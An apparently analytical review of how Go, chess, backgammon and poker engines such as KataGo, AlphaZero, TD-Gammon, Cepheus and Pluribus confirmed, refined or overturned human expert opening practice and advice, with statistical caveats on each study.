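The first factor weakens links as the distance *d* grows, on a scale *L*₀ that shrinks as the board fills. Δ*ᵢ* and Δ*ⱼ* are the changes in forecast ownership, so nodes that respond to the same added stones are strongly linked. The factors *E* depend on the size of a zone and on a group's liberties, the empty points next to it. The tension of the position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. The *tension load* of a set of games is the sum of the average tension at each of the first 200 moves.

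The tension load of top professional games was fairly stable between 1980 and 2007. It began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. Around the middle of the game, tension is slightly higher in Leela Zero's games than in those of post-2016 professionals, and lowest in those of earlier professionals.

The researchers connect the start of the rise with early Monte Carlo programs such as Crazy Stone. This is not very convincing, because Go programs of that period were far weaker than professionals, who could learn little from them. The figures use about 150 games for each four-year period, so a change in the players or tournaments sampled could also have contributed. If the early rise is real, professionals started to move towards the engines' style before they had a strong engine to imitate. The peak after 2016 is consistent with professionals then learning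 from engines, but it doesn't prove that they did.

Among human players, tension falls steadily from beginners to the strongest ranks, so a general improvement in skill is a poor explanation for the recent rise among professionals. Random moves also produce more tension than professional play for most of the game, because they leave weak stones everywhere. Beginners produce even more, since they crowd into local fights.

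To separate these kinds of tension, the researchers also measured the distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones. On these two measures, modern professionals are close to strong engines and far from beginners and random play. They moved closer to the engines mainly because they capture more stones than earlier professionals did. But professionals since 2016 also play slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones than their predecessors, while the sample of tournament engines does the opposite.

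The comparison relies on KataGo's forecasts to determine what is unsettled. These were checked against Leela Zero's, but both engines learned from self-play and could share the same blind spots. A group that KataGo rates as safe might also have worried the players a great deal.

In balanced positions, human error rates rise through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while the tournament engines' error rates stay low. Professionals seem to have learned to accept more unsettled positions, but not to resolve them as well as engines do.

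### How often professionals match the engines

The published match rates do not give a reliable figure for professionals today. The 40% found by Shin and colleagues covers the first 60 moves of games since 1950, a period mostly before engines. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (Yangcheng Evening News, 羊城晚报, 2026) puts the match rate of Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, at 37.5% and the average at 28.5%, but it gives no source for these figures and doesn't specify which moves they include.

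The two sets of numbers probably differ because they come from different engines, search settings or parts of the game. Otherwise, they would mean that the average professional since 1950 played more like an engine than Shin Jin-seo does, although he trains with engines for more than ten hours a day. Match rates are only comparable when the method stays the same, as in *PGD*, which found a rise after 2016.

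Even if Shin Jin-seo matches the engine nine percentage points more often than average, he may just pick the engine's first choice more often when several moves are equally good.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The July 2026 match in Seoul tested how well Shin Jin-seo, the most engine-trained professional, could do against the engine KataGo. Shin played Black and placed two stones before KataGo's first move. Lantz's *go lives* explains that White's compensation was half a point instead of the usual seven or so. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards and had 20 seconds a move.

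The Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報), in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), puts Black's initial lead at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99%. But Shin Jin-seo had told reporters that he never beat KataGo with two stones in training and needed three to have a chance. An estimate like 99% only makes sense if both sides play about equally well from there. The same caution applies to studies that score human moves by an engine's winning probabilities, because a move that slightly lowers an engine's chance of winning may seriously lower the chance of a person who can't handle the resulting position.

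KataGo won the first game, on 17 July. Its second stone, the third move of the game, surprised Shin Jin-seo so much that he thought of asking for a restart. He told reporters that all his preparation had come to nothing and that he never recovered his composure. According to the Yangcheng Evening News, he made no mistakes in the opening, but his lead gradually shrank. A slight error at move 90 then forced him to attack a group in the centre, and the attack failed. There is no evidence that the third move itself gained KataGo any points.

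Preparing for an engine is difficult even for someone who usually agrees with its moves. A player who could predict each opening move 80% of the time would have only about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) of predicting five in a row. KataGo also varied its openings, starting the third game on a 3-4 point, unlike the first two. But professionals rarely play each other with handicap stones, so its opponent's surprise in these games is weak evidence about gaps in ordinary opening theory.

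Shin Jin-seo won the second game by 4.5 points. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, describes this as the first win by a professional against KataGo in an official game, even with a two-stone handicap. He won the third game by 11.5 points on 21 July (천, 2026, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*), taking the match 2–1.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, dated 5 September 2026, describes the same victory of 21 July. The headline leaves out the handicap, without which Shin Jin-seo would have had little chance.

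He won by keeping the games simple. In the second game, he relied on the long "flying knife" joseki, and in the third, the players mostly competed for territory without a major fight. The Yangcheng Evening News explains that when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent has to assume that it has already found an answer. He had a lead to protect and could calculate less than the engine, so he had good reason to avoid the complicated positions that engines handle well.

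## How engines changed chess opening practice

Chess professionals had strong engines about twenty years before Go professionals did. They began preparing with engines in the late 1990s, when these still used handwritten evaluations. DeepMind published the first games of AlphaZero, a neural engine, in December 2017. Leela Chess Zero, also a neural engine, followed in 2018, and Stockfish added a neural network in 2020. Comparing human games from before and after these dates shows what players may have learned from each kind of engine.

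### First moves and replies

Olson (2026), in *How chess openings rose and fell, 1850 to 2026*, tracks openings through 1.2 million tournament games.

| Choice | Before engines | With engines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.e4, share of all games | 93% in the 1860s, 33% in the 1930s | About 43% |
| 1.d4, share of all games | About 52% in the 1930s | About 37% |
| 1...Nf6, share of replies to d4 | Under 3% in the 1900s, over half in the 1920s | Over half |
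| 1...c5 (Sicilian), share of replies to e4 | 5–10% until about 1920, over 40% in the 1960s | 40–50% |
| 1...e5, share of replies to e4 | About 85% in the 1860s | About 20% in the 1990s, almost 40% in the 2020s |

The largest changes in opening choice came before engines. In the 1920s, the Hypermodern school argued that a player could let the opponent's pawns occupy the centre and then attack them from a distance, and 1...Nf6 became the main reply to 1.d4. Since engines arrived, the shares of White's first moves have changed by less than ten percentage points. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) also finds that these shares were nearly stable from 1960 to 2015. Olson's sample includes all recorded games before 1970 but only games between players rated at least 2400 afterwards, so comparisons across 1970 are less reliable than those within the engine era.

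The recovery of 1...e5 is the biggest change in the engine era at this level of detail. With White playing 1.e4 in about 43% of games, the share of all games that begin 1.e4 e5 rose from about 9% to 17%. Olson credits engines with making solid defences such as the Berlin and the Petroff (2.Nf3 Nf6) respectable again. This is only partly right for the Berlin, which Kramnik revived in 2000 even though engines evaluated it unfavourably.

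### Two generations of engines

Practice changed more a few moves into the game. In the Najdorf, a form of the Sicilian that Black reaches with 5...a6, White has many sixth moves of similar strength. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* shows that 6.f4 became obsolete while 6.h3 quickly gained popularity. In the Caro-Kann, players gradually abandoned the exchange variation, 3.exd5, which engines rate lower than 3.e5. The study links both trends to engines, but its data end in 2019 and mostly reflect engines with handwritten evaluation functions.

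Neural engines then overturned some of the older engines' advice. One example is the Catalan, where White often gives up a pawn for long-term pressure from a bishop on g2. After 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nf3 d5 4.g3 Be7 5.Bg2 0-0 6.0-0 dxc4 7.Qc2 b5 8.a4 b4 9.Nfd2, older engines favoured 9...c6, which leaves Black a pawn up. Hikaru Nakamura had played it several times with good results from the opening. Doknjas's *The AI Revolution in Chess* describes how Alexander Grischuk beat Nakamura in this line in Moscow in 2019 by slowly taking squares away from Black's queen. Leela Chess Zero also won games against Stockfish from the same line.

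Later that year, Magnus Carlsen revived the variation for Black with 9...Nd5, which gives up a pawn for quick development, and beat Ding Liren. He had prepared the idea for his 2018 world championship match. Boris Gelfand soon found a critical answer, 17.h4. Within about a year, players had switched from one ninth move to another, but the Catalan's reputation had not changed. It was mainly handwritten engines that had rated the discredited move highly, so this is weak evidence against human opening theory.

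Neural engines also revived neglected lines. *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (2/2)* (Doknjas, 2022) gives two examples from 2019. Daniil Dubov introduced new ideas in a rare variation of the Tarrasch Defence, and Carlsen soon adopted it. An old system in the Rossolimo Sicilian became popular when newer engines suggested 10.Be3 instead of the usual 10.Nbd2.

### The march of the rook's pawn

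The best-known idea from neural engines is to push the h-pawn, which starts in front of a rook, towards the enemy king. Players had long pushed this pawn to exchange it and attack along the open h-file with a rook, but they usually finished developing their pieces first. A player in the Chess.com thread *Have lines including h4 been on the rise since AlphaZero* notes that Maxime Vachier-Lagrave played h4 on move three against Peter Svidler in 2021, and says that people would have frowned on this 20 years earlier.

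AlphaZero often advanced its h-pawn to h6 as White or h3 as Black and left it there instead of exchanging it. A white pawn on h6 takes the g7 square from Black's king, which can then get trapped on the back rank. This advantage lasts, so White doesn't need to attack immediately. In one of AlphaZero's test games, the players exchanged queens by move 13, yet the advance to h6 on move 19 still led to a win.

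Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied many unpublished AlphaZero games for their 2019 book *Game Changer*. They found that the program seemed to value king mobility (the number of squares available to a king) more than traditional engines did. A pawn on h6 reduces that number.

Nielsen (2019), in *When Magnus met AlphaZero*, describes how the idea reached Carlsen, whose analytical team Nielsen led. In June 2019, Carlsen played Shakhriyar Mamedyarov in the Grünfeld Defence, where Black's bishop on g7 gives the h-pawn a target:

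- **Moves 11 and 12.** Carlsen castled and let Black's queen take the pawn on a2.
- **Moves 13 to 15.** He played h4, h5 and h6. Black's bishop retreated to h8, where it hemmed in its own king.
- **Move 16.** He advanced a centre pawn to e5, which shut the bishop in. If Black tried to free it by moving the f-pawn, White could often give a dangerous check on the diagonal from a2 to g8.

Black was a pawn up and faced no immediate threat, but Nielsen considered the position strategically lost. Mamedyarov still drew in 46 moves, so the game is better evidence that Carlsen trusted the idea than that the idea wins by force.

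Two months earlier, Mamedyarov had a chance to use the same plan against Carlsen. He already had a black pawn on h4, but he put a rook on the h-file and exchanged the pawn in the traditional way. Neither the commentators nor the players mentioned pushing it to h3. According to Nielsen, Stockfish at first rated that push poorly, then rated it 0.00 (level), the same as several other moves.

Other elite players took up the h-pawn advance. *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* (Doknjas, 2022) dates the sharp rise of one Grünfeld line to 2019. In *AlphaZero at the Candidates 2020*, the blogger vinniethepooh reports that Fabiano Caruana, Ian Nepomniachtchi, Ding and Anish Giri all pushed their h-pawns in that tournament, which selects the world champion's challenger. *Shankland's AlphaZero Attack in the London System* describes a 2025 game from Prague in which Sam Shankland's h-pawn was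 deep in Black's position by move 10. These examples show that the idea spread, but not how common it became.

Doknjas points out that players knew the advance to h6 in the Grünfeld long before AlphaZero. Neural engines rated it more highly than people and older engines had. Carlsen said he had become "a very different player in terms of style", and credited both AlphaZero and Dubov.

### How sound was the old theory?

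None of these cases shows how much players of earlier eras were losing in the opening, and studies of historical accuracy often leave the opening out. Ferdy's *Evaluation of moves from World Championship Games* starts its analysis at move 12, as did Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko's study of the champions. *Exact, Exacting* finds that players' average loss in world championship games dropped further from about 2007, but it covers whole games. Better opening preparation and better play later in the game may each explain part of the drop.

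Indirect evidence suggests that the main openings were sound. Grandmasters have prepared with superhuman engines for two decades and still choose between the same four first moves. Human results also differ little between these moves. In the database statistics that Doknjas reproduces, White scores 53% with e4, 55% with d4 and 56% with Nf3 or c4. White also scores 56% with g3, although players choose it about one-sixtieth as often as e4, so popularity is a poor guide to small differences in quality.

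*Diversifying AI* (2023) trained a group of AlphaZero players with an extra reward for playing differently from one another. In eight popular opening positions, they chose different moves, all of which grandmasters play at the highest level. This supports the view that human theory had found most of the good options. It's weaker evidence that the options are equally good, because the training rewarded variety.

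Engines can't easily rank such close options either. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) picked the replies that scored best in a survey of games between weakened versions of Stockfish. In new games, these replies did no better than letting Stockfish choose freely. Chance alone can make one reply look best. Suppose 20 replies each have a true expected score of 50%, and each gets 100 games, half of them drawn. The standard error of each score is then about 3.5 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will score around 57% on average.

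Players and engines can therefore agree that several moves are nearly equal and still choose different ones. Mamedyarov did not push his pawn to h3, the move Nielsen expected of AlphaZero, but if Stockfish is right that both moves keep the game level, he lost nothing by it. The old theory agrees with engines more closely on which openings are playable than on which one to play.

### What players copy

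If many moves are playable, social influences can affect the choice. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* estimates these influences in games between players rated at least 2000. Its baseline assumes that players copy at random from the previous year's games, so each move's expected share stays the same. The full model gives move *i* a weight of

*αᵢ* = exp(*βᵢ* · *yᵢ*) × *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*/*N*) × *xᵢ*

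and its expected share next year is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Here *xᵢ* is the number of games with the move this year, out of *N*. The function *fᵢ* raises or lowers the weight according to the move's popularity. The list *yᵢ* contains the move's average result, its average result among the top 50 players and its frequency among them, and *βᵢ* measures how much each of these matters.

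The study fits the model to three positions and finds a different influence in each:

- **Popularity.** After 1.d4, players favour both ...d5 and ...Nf6 more when the move is less common. The effect is small, at most 1.9 percentage points away from random copying.
- **Success.** In the Caro-Kann, White's exd5 declined partly because players who chose it were getting poor results.
- **Elite players.** The rise of h3 in the Najdorf follows the results of the top 50 players who used it.

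For many other moves, past results had no clear influence. This is reasonable, because a win depends on dozens of later moves. Players may also avoid a popular line because opponents have prepared for it.

The preference for rarer moves has another possible explanation. If two replies are about equally good and their shares fluctuate around a stable level, each will tend to fall after a high year and rise after a low one. This would appear in the model as a preference for rarity even if nobody was trying to be different. Players at the very top strongly favored one reply, answering d4 with ...Nf6 in all but one game in the world championship matches of 2016, 2018 and 2021.

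The model doesn't include engine evaluations, so a player who copies h3 from a champion looks the same in the data as one who checks the move with an engine before copying it.

### Narrower openings among online players

Most chess players are much weaker than these masters and use engines mainly to review their own games. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied 52,000 players on Lichess, where anyone can have Stockfish review a finished game for free. They measured opening diversity as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so diversity is 1 when all openings are equally common and close to 0 when a few dominate.

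Players who seek feedback may differ from those who don't, so Riedl and Bogert used 42 updates to the site as natural experiments. The release notes of 24 updates mentioned "analysis", and the other 18 served as a comparison. In the 15 days after the analysis-related updates, diversity fell by 0.14 standard deviations relative to the 15 days before. After the other updates, it rose by 0.19. Diversity did not change significantly around randomly chosen dates. With 30-day windows, the fall after analysis-related updates was 0.27.

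This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of users and non-users, but the first result is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.043), and an update that mentions analysis may not have changed how many players asked for feedback. The researchers describe the daily figures as covering the whole site, but the figures probably come from their sample of games against computer opponents, which people play mainly for practice. They excluded days with fewer than 100 games, a cutoff that would be unnecessary for the whole site because Lichess hosts about three million games a day.

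Individual players also became slightly more likely to repeat a recent opening as they received more feedback. This doesn't show that they had found better openings. After correcting for motivation, Riedl and Bogert found that feedback had no average effect on players' accuracy.

### Tension on the chessboard

*AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) compares 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 tournament games between Stockfish and Leela. It uses a network with a link wherever a piece attacks an enemy piece, protects a threatened friendly piece or guards an empty square the opponent could enter. The network's largest eigenvalue measures strategic tension, as in the Go study. In the chess version, the links depend only on the rules, so an engine's blind spots can't distort the measure.

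Tension rises over the first 15 moves, stays high until about move 30 and then falls, more slowly in engine games than in human ones. The paper's main text says the human peak is higher and attributes it to memorised openings, which can last about 20 moves. After that, people have to calculate for themselves and tend to simplify. However, an appendix says the human peak is lower, so the finding that engines keep the tension up for longer is more secure.

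The study can't show that engines choose tenser openings than people, because the organisers of those engine tournaments impose the opening moves. Higher tension also isn't always a sign of skill. It rises with rating among human chess players but falls in Go, and random moves produce more of it than either grandmasters or engines do. But if Cerioli and colleagues are right about memory, opening preparation lets people enter complicated positions they would otherwise avoid.

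### Why players leave the engine's line

An engine ranks moves on the assumption that strong play will follow. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that engine evaluations often have little practical value for people, because a player may have to find a precise sequence of best moves to gain the predicted advantage. A grandmaster may sensibly prefer a lower-ranked move that is easier to follow up or harder for the opponent to answer.

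Suppose the engine's first choice has an expected score of 0.52. A surprising alternative scores 0.49 if the opponent finds the one good reply and 0.70 otherwise. If the opponent finds it with probability *q*, the alternative is better when

0.49*q* + 0.70(1 − *q*) > 0.52

which holds whenever *q* is below about 86%. The same move can be a mistake against an engine and the best choice against a person. It also loses much of its value once opponents have studied it, which gives players a reason to keep varying their openings.

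*Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022) suggests that steering games into fewer openings lets experts rely on memorised moves, which saves time and reduces fatigue. A slightly inferior line that a player knows well can be safer than the line an engine rates highest.

Players can borrow an engine's move from an opening the engine would avoid. Against Wesley So in 2019, Carlsen used a pawn sacrifice, 10...f4, from an AlphaZero training game. The researchers had imposed the first nine moves of that game, and AlphaZero then chose the sacrifice as the best move in a position it rated as poor for Black. Carlsen chose to enter the position and drew, which was enough to win the tie-break.

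Carlsen's championship record also suggests that departing from the engine's choices can help a player. ChessBase's *Discussion about the level of play at the World Championship match* (2024) reports two measures by Mehmet Ismail. Viswanathan Anand's moves lost the least by an engine's standards, but Carlsen had the highest "GI" score, which ChessBase interprets as a sign that his deviations provoked more mistakes from his opponents. The two champions also faced different opponents, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

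In a more recent example, Javokhir Sindarov won the 2026 Candidates with 10 points from 14 games, according to Lichess (2026). He had won five of his first six, according to Chess Engine Lab's *A Visual Recap of the 2026 Candidates Tournaments* (2026). The Chess.com blog post *Candidates 2026* (2026) contrasts his unusual, provocative moves with the deep engine preparation of Caruana, whom he beat in the fourth round. One tournament can't establish that these moves won it for him, but it shows that a player known for such moves can still win at the highest level.

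Engines may make surprise more valuable. Many professionals have warned that play could become more uniform if everyone studies the same recommended moves. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) reports that a survey of expert players at 18 universities supports this concern. If more players prepare the same lines, an unusual move is more likely to catch an opponent unprepared.

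### Why Go seems to have changed more

Professional Go players dropped their five favourite corner patterns (joseki) within a few years of getting engines, while the main chess openings changed less suddenly. Part of this difference arises because joseki are longer sequences than first moves. They are more like the Catalan and Najdorf lines, in which chess practice also changed quickly. First moves changed only modestly in both games after engines arrived, and less than they had between the world wars.

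Timing probably explains some of the rest. By 2017, chess players had been correcting their openings with engines for about twenty years, while Go players received two decades' worth of corrections at once. The slow recovery of 1...e5 fits this. Scoring may matter too. A small disadvantage in chess often still leads to a draw, so players can keep several slightly inferior openings with little risk. In Go, which normally has no draws, one lost point can decide the game.

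*Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* offers a third explanation, based on preparation. Chess players have reason to avoid popular lines because opponents can study them in depth with engines. Go has so many possible openings that studying any one of them is less useful, so players may follow the popular choice and try to win later. The study compares its results with older work on Go, which found that players favoured one common first move more as it became more popular. The narrowing on Lichess is compatible with this account, since amateurs rarely face opponents who have prepared specifically for them.

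Researchers could test these explanations by applying the concentration index from the joseki study to the first eight moves of elite chess games, year by year from 1990. If timing is the main cause, the concentration of openings should have changed most around 2000, when grandmasters first got strong engines. If preparation is the main cause, elite chess should have stayed varied throughout, even at the depth where Go became less varied.

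## Backgammon and poker programs against expert advice

Researchers have used backgammon and poker programs to test individual pieces of expert advice. A backgammon program can play out the same decision thousands of times with different dice to show which choice wins more. One two-player form of poker is small enough for a program to compute almost perfect play. In both games, researchers compared human advice with the play of self-taught programs, one decision at a time. For backgammon, they also estimated how much following the advice hurt a player's results.

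### How TD-Gammon learned

In backgammon, each player moves 15 checkers along a track of 24 points, in opposite directions, as the dice allow. The first player to take all their checkers off the board wins the stake, or double the stake if the opponent has taken none off. Landing on a lone enemy checker hits it and sends it back to the start. A player makes a point by placing two or more checkers on it, which blocks the opponent from landing there. The notation 6/5 means moving a checker from the player's 6-point to their 5-point. A player's *equity* is the average amount they can expect to win, here in stakes per game.

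Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that learned by self-play, starting from random moves. It scored every legal move and chose the one with the best expected result. After each move, training changed the network's weights *w* by

Δ*w* = α (*Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇*Y*ₖ, summed over *k* = 1 to *t*

*Y*ₜ is the network's estimate of the result at move *t*, so the error is the change from one estimate to the next. The gradient ∇*Y*ₖ gives the effect of each weight on the estimate at move *k*. The constant α sets the size of the correction, and λ sets how far back it reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

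The earliest networks received only the number of checkers on each point. After 200,000 games, the best of them played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. TD-Gammon 1.0 and all later versions also received Neurogammon's hand-designed features, which encoded concepts that experts considered important. These versions were much stronger. Version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games.

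TD-Gammon's opening preferences are therefore not a purely independent discovery, although none of the features recommended an opening move.

### Slotting or splitting

The best-known disagreement concerns the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. Players usually use the larger number to bring a checker down from the 13-point, and then have two main ways to play the 1:

- **Slotting** (6/5) puts a lone checker on the 5-point, the most valuable point to make early. The opponent hits it with 15 of the 36 possible rolls. If the opponent misses, the player can usually make the point on the next turn.
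- **Splitting** (24/23) separates the two rearmost checkers. This risks little and makes it easier for them to escape or to make a point on the opponent's side.

Tesauro writes that experts had slotted almost universally for 30 years. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon that favoured splitting. A few top players tried splitting, with some notable tournament success, and by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

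The change from slotting to splitting brought back an older human practice. According to Robertie (2006), in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, players had split for at least 150 years before the 1970s. Slotting then took over with a new generation, many of them chess masters, who wanted to build long blockades quickly.

The evidence for splitting came from *rollouts*, in which a program plays the game out thousands of times after each candidate move and compares the average results. A rollout underrates moves that lead to positions the program plays badly, and some top players suspected that this had happened with slotting. When a slot is hit, the player often ends up in a back game, holding points deep in the opponent's territory and waiting for a late chance to hit. The early programs played back games horribly, according to Robertie. Woolsey (1995) gave the same warning in *Opening Rolls*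 and reported that three programs together rated the two plays about equal for 2-1, but rated splitting clearly better for 4-1 and slightly better for 5-1.

The doubters were partly right. As programs got better at back games, slotting rose in value for all three rolls, and for 2-1 it became the preferred play. Keith (2006), in *How to Play the Opening Rolls*, gives rollouts by the program GNU Backgammon, along with the choices of mostly advanced players on an online server between 1994 and 2004:

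| Roll | Equity of splitting | Equity of slotting | Better play | Players who split | Players who slotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | +0.0045 | +0.0088 | Slot, by 0.0043 | 60.1% | 35.6% |
| 4-1 | +0.0024 | −0.0063 | Split, by 0.0087 | 74.5% | 20.3% |
| 5-1 | +0.0056 | −0.0031 | Split, by 0.0087 | 72.8% | 23.8% |

With 2-1, most of these players made the choice that TD-Gammon had recommended and later programs ranked second. The early programs also seem to have exaggerated the difference between slotting and splitting. *Woolsey-Bagai Match* gives TD-Gammon's figures for 5-1, which put splitting ahead by 0.027, three times the gap in Keith's rollout. Tesauro found that TD-Gammon's estimates were often off by a tenth of a stake or more, but these errors mostly cancelled when it compared similar positions. They may have cancelled less here because slotting and splitting lead to different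 kinds of games.

Robertie explains why the best play depends on the number rolled with the 1. A 4 brings a checker to the 9-point, where 30 of the 36 next rolls make a good blocking point anyway, so there is less reason to risk slotting with the 1. A 2 brings the checker only to the 11-point, where it helps much less, so the risk is worth taking. Robertie considers slotting with 4-1 a substantial mistake, but in Keith's rollout it loses only as much equity as slotting with 5-1, and Keith thinks it might even come out ahead as programs improve.

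The match score can also change which play is better with an opening 2-1. eXtreme Gammon's *Opening at 4 away*, from an opening book that users of a newer program last updated in 2013, rates slotting 0.0087 higher than splitting when the players need four and five more points to win the match. When the player needs four points and the opponent needs one, eXtreme Gammon rates splitting 0.034 higher.

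All these gaps are small compared with the luck of the dice. Given the spread of results in Keith's rollout, a player would have to try each play with 2-1 about 830,000 times for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. This may help explain why players argued about the roll for so long.

### Other backgammon advice

Programs confirmed the usual way to play some other opening rolls. With 3-1, 99.9% of the players in Keith's survey made their 5-point, and the rollout gives this play an equity of +0.167, the highest of any opening roll. With 4-2, 99.8% made their 4-point, and the rollout supports that play too.

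The usual play with 5-2 fared worse. When Robertie asked sixteen experts in 1984, all of them brought two checkers down from the 13-point. They avoided splitting the back checkers with the 2 because a reply of double 5 would be devastating, though it comes up only once in 36 rolls. GNU Backgammon rates the split 0.0055 higher. Keith calls the old opinion "dead wrong", which is too harsh for such a small difference.

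Many players in the 1970s made a larger mistake with an opening 5-3, bringing two checkers down instead of making their 3-point. This loses about 0.06 in equity in the rollout, a difference large enough that about 4,300 games with each play would meet the same statistical standard. Players began to correct the mistake themselves in the 1980s, before TD-Gammon.

Tesauro also describes a middle-game position from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, made a move that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon would have used half the roll to move two checkers from the 21-point to the 17-point. Its rollout estimated the gain at nearly a tenth of a stake, about 20 times the gap between slotting and splitting with 2-1. Although this estimate came from the same program that recommended the move, most experts accepted it and began to rate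 the 17-point more highly.

### Why poker players mix their actions

In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player has two private cards and shares up to five cards on the table with the others. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise (increase the bet). Before seeing their cards, two players must place bets, one called the small blind and the other the big blind. The big blind is usually twice as large and is the unit for measuring results.

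In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, so there is a best move that a player can make every time. In poker, a predictable player gives away information. If a player bets in some situation only with the best possible hand, opponents will learn to fold every time (Brown and Sandholm, 2019).

To see how often to bluff, suppose the pot is 100 on the last round and a player bets another 100, either with an unbeatable hand or as a bluff. The opponent has a hand that beats only a bluff. Calling wins 200 against a bluff and loses 100 otherwise. If a fraction *b* of the bets are bluffs, calling breaks even when

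200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) = 0

which gives *b* = 1/3. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent can always fold, and the strong hands earn nothing extra. If the player bluffs more often, the opponent can always call. The opponent has to mix too. A bluff wins 100 if the opponent folds and loses 100 if the opponent calls, so the opponent should call half the time.

These frequencies form an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Calling and folding have the same expected value for the opponent, so neither is a mistake in any one hand. The exact-match measure used for chess and Go therefore works badly in poker, where one has to compare how often players choose each action instead.

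Darren Elias, a professional who played against the poker program Pluribus, told Carnegie Mellon University that people also try to use mixed strategies, but most can't randomise their actions perfectly and consistently, Smithsonian Magazine reports.

### Cepheus and two-player limit hold'em

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of a 2015 paper, present Cepheus, a strategy for two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. They computed it by self-play, using counterfactual regret minimisation. For each decision, the program keeps a running total of each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the program's current mix of actions. It then plays actions with higher positive regret more often. Cepheus used a variant that resets negative totals to zero, so the program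 returns to an action that once looked bad as soon as it proves useful.

After Cepheus had trained for 68.5 days on 200 computers, a perfect opponent could win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from it on average. Someone who played the perfect counter-strategy 12 hours a day for 70 years, about 61 million hands, could not reliably detect an edge that small. Bowling's team therefore calls the game "essentially" solved.

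Cepheus's play supported the conventional advice against *limping*, which means calling as the first action instead of raising. Players had disagreed about whether some hands justified limping, but the usual view was that raising is better because the opponent may fold at once. As the dealer, who acts first, Cepheus limps only 0.06% of the time, and never more than 0.5% of the time with any hand.

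It differed from common practice in three other ways:

- **The last raise.** Some strong players make the final raise allowed in the first round with many different hands when they are the dealer. Cepheus almost never does. With a pair of aces, the best starting hand, it makes that raise less than 0.01% of the time, and with a pair of twos, the most likely hand for it, 0.06%.
- **Which hands to play.** After the dealer raises, Cepheus continues with a broader range of hands than most people do.
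- **Low pairs.** It is much more likely than people are to re-raise with a low pair, such as threes or fours.

The paper gives no overall frequencies for the last two differences. Bowling and colleagues also warn that other equilibria may play differently. Any equilibrium would be safe to use in a two-player game like this one, so the rarity of the last raise doesn't show that making it loses money. Researchers could test this by recomputing the game with that raise forced for certain hands and comparing the results.

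Cepheus's matches against visitors to a website can't settle this either, because the results combine all of the visitors' mistakes. Among people who had played at least 500 hands, the best fifth lost 0.087 big blinds per hand to Cepheus.

### Pluribus and six-player hold'em

Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus plays six-player no-limit hold'em. It learned by self-play, starting from random play and using no human games. In 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time, it won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025.

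Pluribus's play also matches the human advice on limping. It tried limping early in training and then gradually dropped it, much as AlphaGo Zero dropped some joseki. Like human experts, it makes an exception for the small blind, who has already put in half the money needed to call. In two-player hold'em, the dealer posts the small blind, yet Cepheus hardly ever limps from that position. One likely reason is that the small blind acts first in later rounds of a six-player game but last in those of a two-player game.

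Pluribus departs from the advice against *donk betting*, which means opening a round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call. Most players regard it as weak, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Players usually wait for whoever raised last, because that player often has the stronger hand and will probably bet anyway. Pluribus makes donk bets "far more often than professional humans do", but Brown and Sandholm don't say how often, or with which hands.

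This is weaker evidence than the Cepheus results. The training method is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with more than two players. The program's overall winnings show that it is strong, but donk bets may have contributed nothing to them. A direct test would be to compute one strategy with donk bets and one without for the same situation, then compare their expected winnings.

### What kind of advice survives

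The table sorts the main cases by whether programs confirmed the human advice or practice, refined it or overturned it.

| Result | Advice or practice | What programs do | Cost of the old way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Make the 5-point with 3-1 | The same | None |
| Confirmed | Don't limp, except from the small blind with six players | The same | None |
| Refined | Slot with 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 | Slot only with 2-1 | About 0.009 stakes with 4-1 or 5-1 |
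| Refined | Fold many hands after the dealer raises | Fold fewer | Unknown |
| Overturned | Bring two checkers down with 5-2 | Split the back checkers | About 0.006 stakes |
| Overturned | Make the last first-round raise with many hands | Almost never make it | Unknown |
| Overturned | Avoid donk bets | Make them often | Unknown |

One hypothesis is that expert advice is more reliable when the situation is common and mistakes have large, quick consequences. Making the 5-point with 3-1 has an obvious, immediate benefit, and raising instead of limping can win the pot at once. The 5-3 opening also fits, since players corrected that relatively large mistake without a strong program.

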